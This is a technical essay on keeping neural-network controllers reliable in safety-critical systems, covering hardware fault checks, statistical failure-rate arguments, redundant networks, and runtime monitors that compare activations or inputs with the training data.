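In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained language models on 15 faulty machines that had failed their cloud provider's tests, and compared the results with those of healthy machines. Three of the faulty machines made no errors in one of the experiments. Another exactly matched its healthy partner for 450 training steps before diverging. One machine made errors at every step when the researchers compared results once per step, but very few when they compared them several times within each step. The extra comparisons left its chips less busy, which the researchers think made errors rarer.

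These chips run in data centres, and safety-critical systems often have more protection. Still, a daily self-test on an idle controller could miss a defect that appears only when the chip is hot and under heavy load.

In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent faults in the circuits of a graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs many large networks, to see what wrong numbers the faults produce. The simulations took more than three million hours of simulator time. About half of the corrupted values became zero. Only 1% became infinity or "not a number", the special values that software often checks for. In the rest, the lowest bits flipped most often and the exponent bits least often.

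Range restriction can rarely catch an erroneous zero, because zero lies inside almost any range and is an ordinary activation in a network that uses ReLU. Low voltage, by contrast, mostly corrupted the highest bits in the circuit that Xie and colleagues analysed, so they could limit the damage with a simple circuit that replaces any out-of-range result with zero. This safeguard would do much less against the permanent defects that Tung and colleagues simulated.

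### Checks that catch hardware faults

A range limit relies on a guess about which values are normal. Other checks need no guess because the correct behavior of hardware is known, unlike the correct result of training. The weights in memory should match the ones the engineers installed, and each multiplication should give the correct product.

A memory checksum can only detect that a bit has changed, but an error-correcting code can also repair it. A simple version arranges the bits in a grid and records whether each row and each column contains an even number of ones. If one bit flips, one row and one column no longer match their records, and the bad bit lies where they cross. If two bits flip in the same row, two columns no longer match but every row does, so the computer can detect the error but not locate it. The codes in common use, known as SECDED, are more compact but likewise correct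 one flipped bit in a block and detect two.

Computers also scrub their memory, which means reading through it at intervals and repairing any errors they find. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) points out that a controller can use a bad weight between checks. In *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*, Ma and Bloom (2026) train a network so that a program can rebuild damaged weights from the undamaged ones. If operators tolerate a 5% rise in the network's error, this method lengthens the interval between scrubs by a median factor of 2.04, compared with 1.62 for the error-correcting code SECDED.

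None of this detects a chip that reads the right weights and multiplies them wrongly. Networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices (tables of numbers), and Huang and Abraham published a way to check this in 1984. Suppose the first matrix has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the second has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which add up to 41 and 93. There is a shortcut to the same totals:

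1. Add up each row of the second matrix: 5 + 6 = 11 and 7 + 8 = 15.
2. Multiply the first matrix by these sums: 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93.

If a flipped bit changes the 22 to 86, the first row of the product adds up to 105 instead of 41, and the computer raises an alarm. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the check takes less than a thousandth as much arithmetic as the multiplication.

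With whole numbers, the totals must match exactly, so the check catches any single wrong entry. Some controllers run on whole numbers, such as the Minecraft agent, which used 8-bit ones. With the rounded numbers that most graphics processors use, the totals differ slightly even on sound hardware, so the check needs a tolerance and misses any errors smaller than that.

Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, measured how many errors a checksum misses with a 16-bit format common in machine learning. After 20,000 multiplications on a healthy graphics processor, Khosla set the tolerance to give about one false alarm per million multiplications. The check then caught 304 of 400 single bit flips in the exponent, or 76%, short of the 90% goal set in advance. It caught none of 600 cases with flips in the lowest bits of the fraction, which changed the affected numbers by up to about 3%. An early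 version of the analysis also had a bug that counted the most obvious errors as passes. When a flip made the checksum infinite or undefined, the program treated the comparison with the threshold as false, so it reported no error.

Real defects were harder to catch. Ma and colleagues found that checksummed multiplication did not reliably detect the errors on their faulty machines, and Khosla reports that it missed them on 14 of the 15. They suggest that the best solution may be to repeat the calculation on another machine and compare the results. According to Tung and colleagues, this takes two copies of the hardware to detect an error and three to correct it.

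### Sound hardware and a rare bad input

If the hardware is sound, none of these checks will find anything wrong. Suppose the tank controller gives a bad command for one unusual combination of readings, which occurs on average once in 10,000 readings. At one reading a minute, that is about once a week. If the readings are independent of one another, the chance of getting through t of them without a failure is

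(1 − 1/10,000)ᵗ

which is very nearly the curve that engineers use for electronic parts with a constant failure rate. The log therefore looks like that of a part with an intermittent fault, even though the network is deterministic and every failure would recur on replay. In practice each minute's readings resemble the previous minute's, so the failures would tend to come in clusters.

Suppose the daily self-test gives the network 100 fixed inputs and compares its commands with those it gave at installation. If the bad combination is not among the 100, the test passes every day. A thousand passes are good evidence that the hardware still works, but they are no better evidence than the first pass that the training was sound. If the engineer instead drew 100 new inputs from the plant's records each day, each sample would have about a 1% chance of including the bad combination. The engineer would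 also need a way to tell that the command was wrong.

### Whether deterministic software can have a failure rate

Safety engineers have traditionally assigned failure rates to parts such as valves but not to software, even though a neural network's failures can look random. The functional safety standard IEC 61508 treats software faults as systematic. Developers must reduce them to an acceptable level by following the standard's rules for software, while the budget for random failures covers hardware.

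Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a trained network needs different treatment because training is a form of curve fitting. A line fitted to one sample would have been slightly different if fitted to another, and decisions that rely on it are wrong with some probability. A network is a much more complicated fit, but the same reasoning applies. They would therefore count the network's errors toward the limit on dangerous random failures, which leaves a smaller allowance for hardware failures.

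In their simplest example, a program sorts objects into "left" and "right" using a single measurement. Suppose left objects measure 0 on average and right objects measure 4, both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the program draws the line at 2. It then misclassifies about 2.3% of each kind. The program always classifies a given measurement the same way, but it has a definite error rate because measurements vary from object to object.

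Braband and Schäbe call this example academic because it assumes that the distribution of the objects is known. Nobody can write down the distribution of camera images during a landing, so for a real network the probability has to come from testing. The probability also depends on the network's surroundings as well as the network itself, so it can change even when the weights stay the same.

The two positions can be combined, because a gap in the training is a systematic fault but the input that exposes it may arrive at random. Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023), in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, do this for networks that detect obstacles on railway lines. They call the networks' classification errors systematic and estimate their probability with statistical tests. However, Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular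 Subsystems*, describes statistical evaluation of safety-related software as "controversial", and regulators have stated that no method yet quantifies the failure probability of an AI component.

### How many failure-free trials are enough

Suppose that each trial fails independently with probability p. The chance that n trials in a row all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. An engineer wants a test that such a controller would rarely pass, say with a probability of at most α:

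(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≤ ln α. Because ln(1 − p) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p)

For p = 10⁻⁴ and α = 0.05, n is 29,956 trials. A controller that fails at least once in 10,000 trials on average would pass this test at most 5% of the time. Engineers therefore say with 95% confidence that a controller that passes has a failure probability below 10⁻⁴. For small p, n is about 3/p, so claiming fewer than one failure in a billion trials requires about three billion trials.

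These figures assume that no trial fails. A test plan that tolerates one failure needs about 47,400 trials to support the same claim. If the engineers retrain the network after a failure, they have a new network and must restart the count from zero.

Braband and Schäbe put the corresponding figures at three million failure-free hours of operation for the lowest of the standard's four safety levels and 300 million for the highest. A thousand machines running day and night would take about four months to reach the lower figure and 34 years to reach the higher one. Because such totals are hard to accumulate, Braband and Schäbe conclude that assessors have to analyse the model itself. That is difficult for a large network because nobody has specified what its internal values should be.

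Test conditions must also resemble service conditions. Suppose a runway-finding network fails only when fresh snow hides the runway markings, which happens once in 50,000 landings at the test airports. The network has about a 55% chance of completing 30,000 landings there without a failure, and the claim that it fails less than once in 10,000 landings would be true at those airports. But at a northern airport where snow hides the markings on one landing in 100, it would fail that often, and the 30,000 test landings would not show this higher rate.

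Braband and Schäbe therefore require all copies of a system to operate in similar environments. This may not be enough for a controller. Its commands help determine which states the plant enters, so a retrained controller can receive different inputs even in the same environment.

Peleska and colleagues try to make the test sample more convincing. They divide the possible images into classes according to how the network processes them, so that the tests exercise the whole network. But how often each class occurs in service still depends on the railway.

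### Randomness in the program

Some controllers make random choices by design. The network gives each possible action a score, and the program converts the scores into probabilities and uses them to pick an action at random. The Minecraft agent's controller works this way. If a dangerous action has a 0.1% probability at each step, the program has a 63% chance of picking it at least once in 1,000 steps.

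Engineers can make such failures repeatable by recording the *seed*, the starting value of the formula that programs usually use to generate random numbers. Using the same seed again reproduces the draw. Alternatively, the program can always take the action with the highest score. This removes the randomness but changes how the controller behaves, so earlier test results may no longer apply.

Other randomness is unintended. Computers round after each addition, so the total can depend on the order of the additions. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 gives 100,000,000, because the numbers that can be represented at that size are 8 apart. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, but subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1. A graphics processor divides a long sum among many small units, and if it combines their results in whatever order they finish, the last digits of the total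 can vary from run to run.

Differences this small are usually harmless. But if two actions have almost equal scores, a difference in the last digit can change which one the network selects, and from then on the plant takes a different path.

A robot policy can succeed in one simulated run and fail in the next, even with the same weights and random seeds. In *Distilling Instructions into Weights* (2026), a policy rerun under these conditions succeeded in 14 of 16 attempts at one task the first time and 8 of 16 the second. On a stacking task, the totals were close, at 26 and 23 out of 64, but 37 of the 64 individual attempts had a different outcome. The cause is uncertain. The simulator, which runs on a graphics processor, may introduce small differences, which could grow because the policy carries out several movements before it uses a new camera image.

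A failed run that succeeds when repeated does not prove a hardware fault. An engineer should replay the recorded inputs through the network alone, because rerunning the whole simulation may give the network different inputs.

Engineers can often remove the unintended randomness. Ma and colleagues used a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) that fixes the order of the instructions, and all of their healthy machines then gave identical results. Khosla ran 44 calculations repeatedly on one graphics processor and also got identical results each time, but warns that this may not hold for other hardware or software. If two identical computers run the same program in a fixed order, any difference in their results points to a hardware fault.

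### Comparing redundant computers

Designers may use different chips for redundant computers so that a flaw in one chip design does not affect them all. But different chips may add numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding, so the computers' commands will not match bit for bit and the comparison needs a tolerance. If the tolerance for the tank is 0.01 cubic metres a minute, rounding will not trigger an alarm, but neither will a fault that shifts one command by 0.009. That fault moves the level by almost half a centimetre a minute until the feedback loop corrects it. As with the threshold for a residual, a tighter tolerance means more false alarms, unless the alarm also requires the difference to last for several readings.

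Allowing a tolerance when comparing two computers' commands does not help when two different actions are both good. If one computer steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, both commands may be safe, but their average leads straight into the obstacle. Fault-free computers that sample their actions at random will often disagree in this way unless they use the same random numbers. For such controllers, it makes more sense to compare the scores each computer gives the possible actions before sampling.

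Copies of one network share its training faults, so engineers can train several different networks and compare their answers. Peleska and colleagues analyse an obstacle detector for freight trains with three modules of two channels each. The system takes the safe option unless all three modules agree. They calculate that, if the channels fail independently, dangerous failures would occur less than once in ten million hours at speeds up to 120 kilometres an hour.

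The assumption that networks fail independently matters a great deal. Suppose each of three networks misses one obstacle in 1,000. If the misses are independent, all three miss the same obstacle once in a billion cases. But if 1% of each network's misses have a cause that makes all three miss, such as thick fog, they miss together about once in 100,000 cases, which is 10,000 times as often.

The networks' failures probably share causes. Networks that start from different random weights may still learn from the same images, with the same wrong labels and the same gaps. If none of those images shows a fallen tree in snow, all three networks may miss one. They may also share a camera. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* lists shared failures as a weakness of replication.

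Testing can reveal shared failures more easily than it can rule them out. It takes about 3,000 failure-free trials to show that one network misses fewer than one obstacle in 1,000. To show directly that all three networks miss the same obstacle less than once in a billion trials, it takes about three billion trials without a joint miss. A million trials would be enough to reveal the 1% overlap, because they would produce about ten joint misses, while independent networks would almost certainly produce none.

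Using different kinds of sensors reduces the overlap. Peleska and colleagues suggest adding radar, laser or infrared sensors to the cameras, and Forsberg and colleagues expect that a landing system will need several types because no single one sees through snow, fog and heavy rain. If networks with different sensors disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but agreement doesn't prove that they are right, because the situation may be missing from all of their training data.

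## Comparing inputs and activations with the training data

To check whether a situation is missing from the training data, an engineer can build a monitor that compares each new case with that data. The monitor can compare either the camera images or the activations they produce. It doesn't need a list of faults or a specification of correct activations. It treats cases similar to the training data as normal and raises an alarm for all others.

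### Three kinds of monitor

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, divide monitors into three kinds:

- An *operational design domain* monitor checks the stated conditions under which the system is meant to work, such as the aircraft's distance from the runway. It usually applies written rules to ordinary sensor readings, so engineers can verify it like other software.
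- An *out-of-distribution* monitor compares the input with the training inputs before the network processes it.
- An *out-of-model-scope* monitor looks for signs of error in the network's activations or output. The model scope is the set of inputs that this particular network handles correctly.

Suppose engineers specify that a runway-detection network will be used only for landings in clear daylight. Fog is then outside the operational design domain. A low winter sun is inside the domain, but it is out of distribution if all the training images were taken in summer. If the network misses the runway in an ordinary summer image, that image is outside the model scope.

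Much of the literature uses "out-of-distribution" for monitors that check activations as well as for those that check inputs. Dario and colleagues separate the two kinds because an unusual activation may come from an unusual input or from the network processing an ordinary input incorrectly.

### A test on runway images

Dario and colleagues tried one monitor of each kind on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The network, a small version of the object detector YOLO, learned from 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways. The test used 2,212 images of 79 other runways. The network's output was a rectangle around the runway, which counted as correct only if its overlap with the true rectangle was at least 70% of the area the two covered together.

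The first monitor checked the aircraft's position and angles, including whether it was between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and rolled by no more than 10 degrees. The second measured four properties of each image: brightness, colour saturation, edge count and entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are). It rejected an image if any of these was more extreme than in almost all the training images. The third checked activations with a box method, explained below.

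The researchers used three measures, each a share of all the test images. The *safety gain* is the share that the network got wrong and the monitor rejected. The *residual hazard* is the share that the network got wrong and the monitor accepted. The *availability cost* is the share that the network got right and the monitor rejected.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
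|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2% | 0 |
| Position and angles | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Activations | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

The three monitors together halve the residual hazard, largely because they reject so many images. They reject 40.8% of the images and catch 48% of the errors, whereas rejecting 40.8% at random would catch about 41%. The network is still wrong on 17.7% of the images that they accept, compared with 20.2% without any monitor. Dario and colleagues note that the monitors' separate gains nearly add up, which suggests that they catch different errors. The activation monitor is the most selective. It rejects 10.6% of the images and catches 20% of the errors, about twice as many as random rejection would.

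The position monitor, by contrast, is meant to keep the network within the conditions that engineers planned for, so rejecting an image that the network would have handled correctly is not necessarily a mistake. Even so, Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reduce availability too much for use in safety-critical systems.

In a second experiment, they added fog, blur, noise or extra brightness to the test images. The image-property monitor rejected nearly every noisy image. The network still got most images with light noise right, so although the monitor caught all the errors, it also rejected 67.9% of all images unnecessarily. The monitor was much less sensitive to blur resembling frosted glass. At medium blur, the network got 38.6% of the images wrong, and the monitor caught less than a sixth of those errors.

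### Storing on-off patterns

Activation monitors of this kind go back to Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*. They worked with classifiers whose units replace negative sums with zero, so each unit is either on (a positive activation) or off (zero). They build the monitor after training:

1. Run the training images through the network again and keep those that it classifies correctly.
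2. For each one, record which units are on in a layer near the output, as a row of ones and zeros.
3. Store these patterns in a separate set for each class, such as "stop sign".
4. Add every pattern that differs from a stored one in at most γ positions. The number of positions in which two patterns differ is their *Hamming distance*.

In service, the network chooses a class, and the monitor raises an alarm if the new pattern is not in that class's set. A larger γ makes the monitor accept more patterns. In a layer of 40 units, each pattern from the training images has 40 neighbours at distance 1 and 780 at distance 2, so γ = 2 can add up to 820 patterns to the set for each original one.

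The tank controller has two hidden units and no classes, so it needs only one set of patterns. When the level is steady and on target, both units are off. When the tank is low and draining slowly, only the first is on, and when the level is on target but falling by half a metre a minute, both are on. If the set contains only these three patterns, the monitor with γ = 0 catches the dangerous command in the overfull tank, where only the second unit is on. With γ = 1 it misses the command, because "off, on" differs from "off, off" in only one position. Even with γ = 0 it would probably miss the command, because the set would probably also contain "off, on". The second unit turns on alone whether the tank is too full by a centimetre or by half a metre, so one moment in the record with the level a centimetre too high is enough to add the pattern.

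Cheng and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, where the network misclassified 1.19% of the images, and on traffic signs, where it misclassified 3.27%:

| Task | γ | Images outside the stored patterns | Share of those misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% |
| Digits | 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% |
| Digits | 2 | 0.6% | 31.66% |
| Signs | 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% |
| Signs | 1 | 15.0% | 19.44% |
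| Signs | 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% |
| Signs | 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% |

For signs, raising γ from 0 to 3 reduces the alarms from 329 to 46 per 1,000 images, while the number of errors among them falls only from 33 to 25. This is a good trade, but the monitor covered only the stop-sign class and a quarter of the layer's 84 units. The trade is worse for digits, where the alarms catch about 69% of the network's errors at γ = 0 and only about 16% at γ = 2.

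Unlike an alarm from a statistical monitor, an alarm from this method proves that no correctly classified training image of that class produced the pattern or one within distance γ of it. Cheng and colleagues argue that this guarantee makes the monitor easier to certify. But an alarm does not prove that the network's decision is wrong. At γ = 0, about nine out of ten alarms were for images that the network had classified correctly.

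### Drawing boxes around activations

An on-off pattern discards the size of each activation, but Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) keep it in *Outside the Box*. For each class, they record the smallest and largest activation of every unit in a layer. These limits form a box with one dimension per unit, so two units give a rectangle. The monitor raises an alarm if any unit's activation falls outside that unit's limits.

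In their example with two units, five training inputs of one class produce these pairs of activations:

(0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.30), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.30), (0, 0.39)

The first unit ranges from 0 to 0.04 and the second from 0.27 to 0.39. The monitor therefore accepts (0.04, 0.39), the corner where both units are at their maximum. No training input produced activations near this corner. The first unit reached 0.04 only when the second was at 0.30, and the second reached 0.39 only when the first was at zero.

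The overfull tank's activations, 0 and 0.50, lie in such a corner of the box around the three normal states above, so the monitor accepts the dangerous command. The box for a layer of 40 units has about a trillion corners, so a training set of 60,000 images leaves nearly all of them empty.

Henzinger and colleagues reduce the empty space by grouping similar activations and drawing a smaller box around each group. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) illustrates the effect with two groups of points: (0.2, 0.8), (0.1, 1.0) and (0.1, 0.5) in one, and (1.0, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.2) in the other. One box around all five points has an area of 0.72. Separate boxes around the two groups have a total area of 0.09, an eighth as much, and exclude the empty corner at (1.0, 1.0).

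Smaller boxes produce more false alarms when training data are scarce. Henzinger and colleagues had fewer than 1,000 training images for each kind of traffic sign, too few for the boxes to cover the normal activations, so they used coarser groups and enlarged every box by 10%. The method's advantage is speed, as checking an image took less than a millisecond on a laptop, even when several layers were monitored. The on-off method ran out of memory on a layer of 84 units.

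Wu and colleagues also draw boxes around the activations from wrong decisions. Their monitor accepts an input if its activations fall only in boxes from correct decisions, marks it as uncertain if they fall in boxes of both kinds, and otherwise rejects it. If many inputs are uncertain even with small boxes, the layer does not separate correct decisions from wrong ones, and choosing different boxes will not fix that.

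### Guaranteeing silence near the training data

Slight changes in lighting can push an activation just outside its recorded range. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) describes this problem in a network that used camera images to compute points for a vehicle to steer towards on a laboratory track. Cheng writes that a false-alarm rate of about 1% is unacceptable for driving.

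Cheng addresses this by allowing for small input changes when building the monitor. For each training input, a program calculates how low and how high every activation could go if each input value changed by up to a chosen amount Δ. In the tank controller, inputs of 0.2 and 0.1 give the first unit an activation of 0.40. With weights of 1.5 and 2.0, a Δ of 0.01 can change this by at most 0.015 + 0.020 = 0.035, so the activation stays between 0.365 and 0.435. The program carries these ranges from layer to layer and enlarges the box to cover them.

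For on-off patterns, the program stores "on" if the whole range is above zero and "off" if none of it is. If only part of the range is above zero, it stores both patterns. The monitor then cannot raise an alarm for any input that differs from a training input by at most Δ in every value.

On the track, this reduced false alarms from 0.62% of images to 0.125%. The monitor detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before. At ten images a second, 0.125% would still average one false alarm every 80 seconds. Cheng also found that some monitors with no false alarms rarely raised any alarms.

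The guarantee prevents some false alarms, but it prevents no misses and can cause them. When the tank is steady and on target, the second unit's sum is zero. With Δ = 0.01, the sum could be anywhere from −0.02 to 0.02, so the robust on-off monitor stores the pattern "off, on" and will always accept the overfull tank.

### Monitoring the output

Some monitors check only the network's outputs, not its internal activations. The simplest use a classifier's confidence, which can be high even for inputs that belong to none of its classes. In *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) gave a classifier of handwritten digits 10,000 pictures of clothing. For about 4,000 of them, it assigned a probability of at least 95% to some digit.

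Another option is to compare the outputs of several networks, called an *ensemble*. Engineers can train them for the same task from different random starting weights, hoping that the training data will make them agree on familiar inputs but leave them free to differ on others. The monitor raises an alarm if the steering angles from five networks range from 6 degrees left to 12 degrees right, but not if they all lie between 1.9 and 2.1 degrees. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) describes ensembles as promising where there is enough computing power, since every network has to process every input. As with redundant networks, though, the monitor cannot detect a mistake that all the networks share.

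### How the methods perform now

On-off patterns and boxes are early designs, but researchers still use and test both. The 2023 tutorial reports that a later version of the on-off method, which stores the patterns on a graphics processor, achieved state-of-the-art results in detecting out-of-distribution inputs. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) sorts monitors into three main groups, according to whether they check inputs, internal values or outputs.

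Ferreira and colleagues write that current research does not allow definitive conclusions about how well these methods work, because evaluations differ and results conflict. In an earlier comparison, some of the same researchers found that several methods performed poorly despite good results in the original papers. Nobody has established which layer to monitor either, since the best choice varies between datasets.

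The share of errors that a box monitor catches depends heavily on the test. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) tested one in 54 experiments that mixed ordinary test images with images of new classes, altered images and images designed to fool the network. On average, the monitor caught 75% of the network's errors, or 77% when the researchers built the boxes only from training images that the network classified correctly. The runway monitor, which also used boxes built only from correct detections, caught 20%.

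On the noisiest runway images, the box monitor did worse than chance. The network was wrong on 81.6% of them, and the monitor rejected about 6% of the wrong answers but 46% of the right ones. One likely reason is that the monitor checks the activations behind each runway the network reports, so it has nothing to check when the network fails to find the runway.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

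Guérin and colleagues' central objection to out-of-distribution detection is that a network may handle an unfamiliar input well and a familiar one badly. They argue that researchers should instead judge a monitor by how well it catches the network's errors.

They also question whether "out-of-distribution" has a clear meaning. One of their classifiers was right on 93.7% of a set of small photographs. When they brightened the photographs by factors of 2, 3 and 4, its accuracy fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. No single factor marks where the photographs leave the distribution. A monitor that rejected every photograph brightened by a factor of 2 would discard about four correct answers for every error it caught.

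Guérin and colleagues then simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector, using their knowledge of which images came from the ordinary test set and which they had added. Images of new classes are the most favourable cases for such a detector, because the network cannot classify them correctly. Even with these images added, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most experiments, because the network also made errors on ordinary images. It missed a larger share when the added images were altered or designed to fool the network.

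The share of errors missed could be far higher in service, where unfamiliar inputs may be much rarer than in such tests. Suppose a network gets all unfamiliar inputs wrong and 5% of familiar ones. A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss about 5% of the errors if half the inputs were unfamiliar, but 83% if only one in 100 were.

### Whether better detectors would help

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that better scoring formulas will not fix the errors that real detectors make. Monitors that read activations measure whether the activations are far from those in training, and monitors that read the output measure whether the network is uncertain about the label. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different source than the training data.

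In one experiment, a network trained to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks was then shown dogs. Its training had not required it to tell cats from dogs, so the two produced very similar activations, and a monitor that relies on activations cannot detect a difference that is missing from them. A standard monitor, which measures the distance of the activations from each class's average, had an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

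Other networks do represent the difference, but along with many irrelevant ones. Li and colleagues found that restricting the distance measure to the most useful directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed examples of the unfamiliar images to find these directions, and the best directions for one set of images worked worse for others.

Uncertainty is also an unreliable sign that an input is unfamiliar. A photograph of several objects can have several correct labels, so the network is uncertain about it, although it may come from the same source as the training data. Networks are also often confident about unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues tested uncertainty monitors on 14 networks, with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. On average, the monitors also accepted more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones.

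They examined several proposed remedies:

- **More networks or more data.** As the training data grow, the networks that fit them become more alike, so their disagreement shrinks even on unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues found this effect with a related method that considers a range of plausible weights for a network's last layer. Detection got worse as they added familiar data.
- **Practice on unfamiliar examples.** Training a network to be unsure about a set of outside images improved detection of most new classes. It also reduced the network's accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of the classes it knew.
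- **An extra "anything else" class.** A network learned to tell keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It then recognised bottles and cans as "anything else", but not hamsters and mice.
- **A model of the training data.** Suppose normal readings follow a bell curve around 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A monitor that models the normal readings exactly treats −2 and 2 as equally suspicious, and its AUROC is about 0.86. A monitor that simply treats higher readings as more suspicious reaches 0.92. It does better only because the unfamiliar readings happen to be high, and nobody could learn that from the normal data.

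Larger networks with broader training did better, but progress was slow on the hardest images.

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang (2024) studies the same limit in general terms, asking when a program can learn to detect inputs of unknown classes from examples of the known ones. Learning here means that, with enough examples, the program will very probably come within any chosen margin of the best possible detector. Fang proves that this is impossible in several settings. It can fail because a program that sees only normal inputs has no evidence about where the others will lie, and the two may overlap. But Fang also finds that some conditions behind these theorems may not hold in practice, and gives conditions under which learning is possible.

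Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, argue that the theory is too pessimistic, since detection works reasonably well in practice. They distinguish uniform learning, where one number of examples is enough for every case the theory covers, from non-uniform learning, where the number may depend on the case. Several problems that are impossible to learn uniformly can be learned non-uniformly. This helps explain why detectors often work, but it is less useful for a safety argument, because an engineer who doesn't know which case applies cannot tell in advance whether the training set is large enough.

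### The case for checking familiarity anyway

The correct output for a camera image is unknown during operation, so every monitor has to rely on indirect evidence. Some monitors learn from recorded failures to predict errors directly, but a new aircraft or reactor should have few failures to learn from. A familiarity monitor needs only the training data. If it uses only the input, engineers can keep it when they retrain the network on the same data, unlike a monitor that stores activations.

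Dario and colleagues defend input checks as a precaution. Their image-property monitor rejected many noisy or foggy images that the network handled correctly, but they consider this acceptable because such conditions are rare. They also recommend checking the operating conditions first, then the input, then the activations. The activation monitor then receives mainly images similar to those in training, where it was most selective. Input checks work as a precaution only if there is something safe to do after an alarm. A pilot who can still see the runway can take over when an image is rejected, but an aircraft landing itself in fog may have no better source of information. Input checks also do little about errors on ordinary images, where the image-property monitor was barely better than rejecting images at random.

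Comparing inputs with the training data can also be useful when it cannot predict whether the network's next answer will be wrong. In the earlier example, a runway-finding network completed 30,000 test landings but was much less reliable at a snowy northern airport. A monitor that detected the snow as unfamiliar could warn the crew that the test landings were no longer good evidence of the network's reliability.

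The frequency of alarms can reveal a change in the data better than any single alarm. Cheng and colleagues proposed in 2018 that developers treat frequent unseen patterns as a sign of such a change and that the network may need an update. At γ = 3, their stop-sign monitor raised about 46 alarms per 1,000 images under test conditions. If it raised 150 per 1,000 after a move to another country, the developers would have good reason to collect new images there and test the network again, even though the network might have read most of the flagged signs correctly.

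## Predicting failure from the activations of robot policies

Unlike aircraft and reactors, robot arms that handle household objects fail often and with minor consequences. Researchers can therefore collect hundreds of failed attempts and train a monitor to recognise the activations that accompany them.

Many of these arms run *vision-language-action policies*, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the black bowl on the plate", into robot motion. Developers start with a network trained on images and text, then train it on recordings of robots at work. OpenVLA, an openly released policy with seven billion weights, outputs one small movement at a time. Others, such as π0, output a short plan of movements called an *action chunk*, carry out the first few and then plan again. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) puts the success rate of such policies at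 80–90% on tasks from their training and 30–60% on new ones. A simulator can label each attempt as a success or a failure, and a person can do the same for a real arm.

### Linear probes

The simplest monitor that learns from such labels is a *linear probe*. It multiplies each activation in one layer by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and converts the sum z into a score between 0 and 1:

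z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

s = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A training program chooses the weights so that activations recorded close to a failure score high and the rest score low. The policy itself does not change.

The tank controller shows what the labels add. Suppose a probe trained on past overflows has weights of −10 and 10 and a constant of −2:

| State of the tank | Activations | Score |
|---|---|---|
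| On target and steady | 0 and 0 | 0.12 |
| On target, falling 0.5 metres a minute | 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.002 |
| One centimetre too full, steady | 0 and 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Half a metre too full, steady | 0 and 0.5 | 0.95 |
| On target, falling 2 metres a minute | 3.9 and 2.0 | almost 0 |

The probe flags the overfull tank, which the box monitor accepted. It also raises no alarm when the drain valve jams open, a case where the activations are unusual but the command is good. But it can do this only because the tank has overflowed before and someone recorded the activations.

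### OpenVLA with part of the image covered

In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) tested OpenVLA on five simulated tasks, with 20 attempts at each. Covering part of the camera image with a black rectangle cut the success rate from 57% to 17%. They recorded the activations in one layer at every step and tested whether a linear probe could identify the last 15 steps before a failure. Software set the time of failure at the first drop, wrong object or stall, or at the end of the allotted time if none of these occurred.

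A probe on layer 16 of 32 reached an AUROC of 0.972, which means that within the failed attempts, it scored a random step shortly before the failure higher than a random other step 97% of the time. Probes on layers 8 and 10 reached 0.952 and 0.801. For comparison, Mahato and Ren measured how much OpenVLA's movements varied when they shifted the image slightly. Its AUROC was 0.496, no better than guessing.

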